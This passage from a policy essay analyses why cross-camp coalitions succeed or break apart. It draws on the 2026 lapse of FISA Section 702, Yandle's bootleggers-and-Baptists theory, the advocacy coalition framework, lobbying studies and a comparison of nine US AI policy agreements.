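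Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, as acting director of national intelligence. On June 11 the House rejected another short extension of Section 702 by 198 to 218. Only seven Democrats voted for it, compared with 147 who voted for renewal in 2024. According to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), the choice of Pulte had hardened opposition even among Democrats who strongly supported the program. The 19 Republicans who voted no included Massie, who cited privacy. Section 702 expired the next day. The privacy coalition had needed Democratic votes to block the extension, and many of those Democrats wanted the program back under different leadership.

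Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the provision lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorizations stay in force until they expire. The last one reportedly dates from March 2026 and lasts a year.

The reformers have also had some success without a warrant requirement. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The bureau had begun to tighten its own approval procedures before Congress wrote them into law in 2024. Fear of losing the program may have encouraged it to do so, though that can't be determined from the numbers.

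After the midterms, supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the new Congress arrived. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill, which was also to carry the chip export controls. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted Congress to act quickly because he expected "a very different 702" in early 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). More than 25 civil society groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defense bill. Wyden, who had fought SOPA 14 years earlier, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

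By mid-November negotiators had not agreed on whether the defense bill would include Section 702. If Congress does nothing, the remaining authority is expected to expire on March 17, 2027. The government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, and it had almost 350,000 targets in 2025.

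## What makes cross-camp coalitions succeed and last

The alliance against SOPA broke up soon after it won in 2012, while left-wing and right-wing critics of warrantless surveillance have worked together since 2013. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have attributed such differences to profit, shared beliefs and the balance of power. Other researchers have measured how often diverse coalitions get what they want from legislators and regulators. Among the nine AI agreements, a coalition's goal mattered more than how much its members had in common, though SB 53 is an important exception.

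### Bootleggers and Baptists

When a state bans Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists approve on moral grounds and bootleggers approve because their legal competitors have to close. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, built a theory of regulation on this example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Moral campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to act, while businesses that expect to profit supply the money. In a 1999 follow-up, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argued that regulation lasts when both groups demand it.

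Bootleggers and Baptists may still want different details. Bootleggers would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want less competition without less drinking. Yandle's best real example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required all new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty eastern coal, since power companies had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

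Chip export controls fit this theory quite well, since American buyers would gain if chips bound for China went to them instead, while pause advocates want fewer chips overall. SB 53 fits less well, because Yandle treats stricter rules for newcomers than for existing companies as a sign that bootleggers are at work, and SB 53 puts its full duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Large companies may have accepted it to avoid a stricter law, but it doesn't protect them from startups. The theory also suggests that a ban on superintelligence will be hard to pass, because it has many moral supporters but no industry that clearly stands to profit.

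A commercial ally can also lose interest. For example, AT&T's protection as a regulated monopoly became less valuable once microwave, computer and satellite technology created markets that regulation kept it from entering. AI changes much faster than telephones did, so a company that supports a rule today may want to escape it within a year or two.

### Shared beliefs and the balance of power

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain policy disputes that last for decades. It divides people's political beliefs into three levels (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012, *The advocacy coalition framework*). In the AI debate, a deep core belief might be a general distrust of government, a policy core belief that AI developers need binding rules, and a secondary belief that they should report incidents within 72 hours. A coalition consists of people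 who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. Its members will compromise on the 72-hour deadline before they give up on binding rules, so the framework predicts that allies and opponents will stay much the same for about a decade.

Tests of these predictions have had mixed results, with some coalitions staying together and others losing members. The framework also predicts that leaders of groups founded for a cause have less freedom to change position than leaders of groups with material interests. That fits the behavior of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which refused to trade away state laws, and OpenAI, which within about a year went from resisting California's rules to asking for stricter ones.

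Coalitions can also form without shared core beliefs. A report from the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) describes "coalitions of convenience", which respond to a particular threat or opportunity and disband once they achieve their goal. Some of them later become more cohesive and last longer.

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) uses the example of Catholics and Protestants in the 16th century to show how an agreement can depend on the balance of power. Both believed that a ruler should suppress false religion, so if they tolerated each other, it was only because neither could win. Rawls calls such a truce a modus vivendi. In an overlapping consensus, by contrast, each side has its own moral reasons to support toleration and would continue to support it after becoming dominant.

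John Rawls's overlapping consensus demands more than an incompletely theorized agreement, whose parties need only accept the same measure, even out of self-interest. He was writing about the basic principles of a constitutional democracy, but his test, whether an agreement survives a shift in power, is also useful for smaller agreements such as individual bills. Conservatives treated the net neutrality campaign more like a truce, and left once Democrats were writing the rules. Donald Trump did the same on surveillance. He wanted to "kill" FISA in 2024 but wanted to renew it as president.

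But agreements based on self-interest can sometimes pass Rawls's test. A party that controls the White House might keep legal limits on the president's power over AI models because it expects to lose the presidency again. Such an agreement could survive several changes of government even if nobody acted on principle.

### How often diverse coalitions win

Four studies examine whether diverse coalitions influence policy, but they measure different things. None measures how long a coalition survives after its campaign.

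Geoffrey Lorenz studied how congressional committees decide whether to consider a bill, a stage most bills never get past. He collected interest groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Other things being equal, larger coalitions tended to do worse than smaller ones, and campaign contributions made no measurable difference. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz suggests that committee chairs, who have little time, see diverse support as a sign that a bill can pass.

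Lorenz uses the 2017 Republican tax cuts to illustrate the difference between a coalition's size and its diversity. More organizations opposed the bill than supported it, but the supporters represented a wider range of interests, and the bill became law. One bill is weak evidence, and the study measured committee action rather than passage.

*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) looks at a later stage, when federal agencies turn laws into detailed rules. Agencies publish a draft and invite comments, and groups that lobby together often sign a joint comment. Dwidar used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases from these joint comments in the final versions of nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. The matches might have come from groups quoting the agency's own draft, so Dwidar removed such quotations from about 225 comments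 and recalculated the scores. The new scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). Matching language still can't rule out that an agency had already planned the change.

Agencies favored coalitions that combined different kinds of organizations, such as a company and a civil liberties group, but combining Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups did not help. Alliances that appeal mainly because both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders belong may therefore gain little from that when they lobby an agency. Support from both parties is more useful in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Heaney and Leifeld (2018) argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may also contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they take its breadth as a sign that it will win.

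Dwidar also found that larger and richer coalitions had more influence. This seems to contradict Lorenz, but Lorenz studied lobbying of congressional committees, while Dwidar studied lobbying of agencies. A committee chair wants to know whether a bill has broad support. An agency needs precise technical language, which groups often have to pay lawyers or researchers to write.

*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined whether 122 coalitions, lobbying on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, got the policies they wanted. Diverse coalitions succeeded significantly more often than less diverse ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less often on issues that attracted little. Junk's explanation is that policymakers worry more about broad support when many groups are watching, and that pressure from rivals gives dissimilar partners a reason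 to overcome their differences. On a quiet issue, the effort of cooperating may outweigh the benefit.

Robin Phinney's book *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) explains why weak groups seek unlikely partners. Phinney studied advocates for poor Americans in the years before the 1996 welfare reform and found that they worked with diverse groups to pool resources and show politicians that their concerns had wide support. In 1995, for example, both antipoverty and anti-abortion groups opposed a "family cap", which would have denied extra benefits for children born to mothers already on welfare. The Senate removed a mandatory cap from its bill, but welfare reform still became law. The book is a detailed study of one policy fight, so it is better evidence of how such coalitions work than of how often they win.

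Dwidar's later research suggests that diversity alone is not enough for a coalition to succeed. *Power to the Partners*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes seven years of research on more than 20,000 organizations and 1,700 coalitions that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice. The successful coalitions had diverse members and were also organized in ways that helped them learn and adapt.

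### The nine AI agreements compared

| Case | Agreement | Goal | Each side's reason | Point of division | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Same measure | Enacting | Hawks want a lead over China; pause advocates want scarce, traceable chips | Whether to trade the controls for a pause | Remote-access rule in force; three bills awaiting the final defense bill |
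| Opposition to licensing | Same opponent | Blocking | Startups fear the cost; open-weights advocates fear losing access; ethics critics distrust the labs | What should replace licensing | No licensing law, but an unpublished federal testing framework |
| Concern about monopoly | Same premise | Mostly blocking | Progressives fear private power; startups fear exclusion; ethics critics want public control | Mergers and regulation of AI development | Administration dismissed the labs' request for an antitrust exemption; no common program |
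| Open weights | Same measure | Blocking | Companies want customers or cheap models; public-interest groups want access; some hawks want American models to spread | Chinese models and the most capable American ones | No ban; officials have discussed mandatory disclosure |
| SB 53 | Same measure | Enacting | Catastrophic-risk advocates wanted disclosure; labor wanted public computing; Newsom wanted lighter rules | Liability, audits and what companies must report | In force since January |
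| Federal preemption | Same opponent | Blocking | Governors defend state power; unions and parents defend existing protections; catastrophic-risk advocates defend frontier laws | What would justify giving up state laws | Moratorium defeated; no federal preemption law |
| Ban on superintelligence | Same measure | Enacting | Catastrophic-risk advocates fear extinction; unions fear job losses; religious groups defend human dignity | China, and who should impose the ban | Statements signed, but no law |
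| Data centers | Same opponent | Blocking | Residents fear higher bills and pollution; pause advocates want less compute | Whether a cleaner, quieter site is acceptable | Industry lost 40 of 41 local votes; no national halt |
| Beliefs about superintelligence | Same premise | Neither | Accelerationists expect abundance; catastrophic-risk advocates expect disaster | Whether to speed AI up or stop it | Some lab leaders want a slower pace; no binding agreement |

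The four coalitions that clearly aimed to block something all succeeded, at least for now or in particular places. Of the three that aimed to get measures enacted, only the one behind SB 53 has a statute, though supporters of chip controls may soon have one too.

Part of this difference arises because most proposals fail anyway, so a group that opposes one can take credit for a defeat it didn't cause. Congress never came close to passing a licensing law, for example. The Senate vote on the moratorium is better evidence that opposition affected the outcome. The House had already passed the provision in a budget bill that Trump signed three days after the Senate vote, so the moratorium would probably have become law if the Senate had left it in.

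Blocking a bill is not always a lasting victory either, as the opponents of licensing found when the White House began controlling releases without a statute.

### Why SB 53 was different

California offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, though the bills had the same author, Democrats controlled the legislature both times, and many of the same groups lobbied. Neither party control nor a new set of allies can easily explain the different outcomes.

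Scott Wiener dropped from the text the duty of reasonable care, the audits and the power to shut models down, so the supporters of SB 53 needed to agree on less. Some of them also had their own part of the bill to support, such as whistleblower protection or the planned public computing cluster, and did not have to share one another's reasons.

Newsom's working group may also have helped. The advocacy coalition framework predicts that opponents are most likely to learn from each other in a forum that follows professional norms and is too prestigious for experts to ignore. Fei-Fei Li, a leading critic of SB 1047, helped lead the group, whose report shaped SB 53. Studies of other policies have found mixed support for this prediction. In California, the group's report and the weaker text arrived together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

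The chip bills are a weaker exception. Hawks and Democrats had enough votes without pause advocates, so if the bills pass, they will show that those two groups can enact a law together.

### Beliefs, attention, money and party control

A shared worldview does not seem to hold a coalition together. Accelerationists and catastrophic-risk advocates agree more than almost any other two camps about what AI may become, yet they want opposite policies. The opponents of preemption agree on much less, but they resisted the moratorium in 2025, a second attempt that winter and the Great American AI Act in June 2026.

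A defender of the advocacy coalition framework could reply that the opponents of preemption do share the key belief, that states should be free to regulate AI. That is a fair answer, but it risks being circular, because any two allies share at least the belief that their measure is good. A proper test would check whether what each group believed before it joined predicted who stayed. It would also need more time, since the framework predicts stability over a decade and this coalition is less than two years old.

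Public attention helped the moratorium's opponents, whose campaign grew after the House voted. This resembles Junk's finding, although Junk measured attention from lobbyists rather than voters. But attention did not save SB 1047, whose supporters and opponents were both diverse. Attention probably helps a broad coalition most when the other side is narrow.

Money matters less than one might expect from the amounts spent. Alex Bores lost in New York despite a large spending advantage, and most of November's AI-funded candidates did about as well as the rest of their party. In Lorenz's data, campaign contributions did not get bills through committee. But money can also support coalitions directly. The Center for AI Safety incubated Humans First, and the Future of Life Institute brought together the groups behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Without that support, those coalitions might not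 exist in the same form.

Party control does not reliably predict who wins. The moratorium failed in a Republican Senate, and California's Democratic governor vetoed a Democratic bill. Party control is a better predictor of when allies split. Left-wing and right-wing critics of big technology companies drifted apart after Republicans took over the antitrust agencies. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act may also split, now that Democrats have won Congress and Representative Lori Trahan wants to leave stronger state laws in place.

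Moral arguments also have to suit whoever is in power. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of Yandle's theory by an economist who had served in several administrations, found that the moral arguments that succeeded varied dramatically between administrations. A safety group might therefore talk about China to one president and about corporate power to the next, but an ally who joined because of the first argument may dislike the second.

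Interest groups have made cross-camp coalitions harder by aligning with parties. *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann, 2025) describes research by Jesse Crosson, who found that groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to unite their party's coalition. Humans First similarly added visa restrictions to its AI policy, which gave left-wing supporters a reason to leave that had little to do with AI.

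Lorenz found that diverse coalitions had more influence over committees under divided government, as in 2007 and 2008, when a Democratic Congress faced a Republican president. The same division will return in January 2027, which should help a bill like the FRONTIER Act get through committee if companies, unions and safety groups all support it. Getting it to a floor vote would be harder, as the sponsors of other AI bills found in the summer of 2026.
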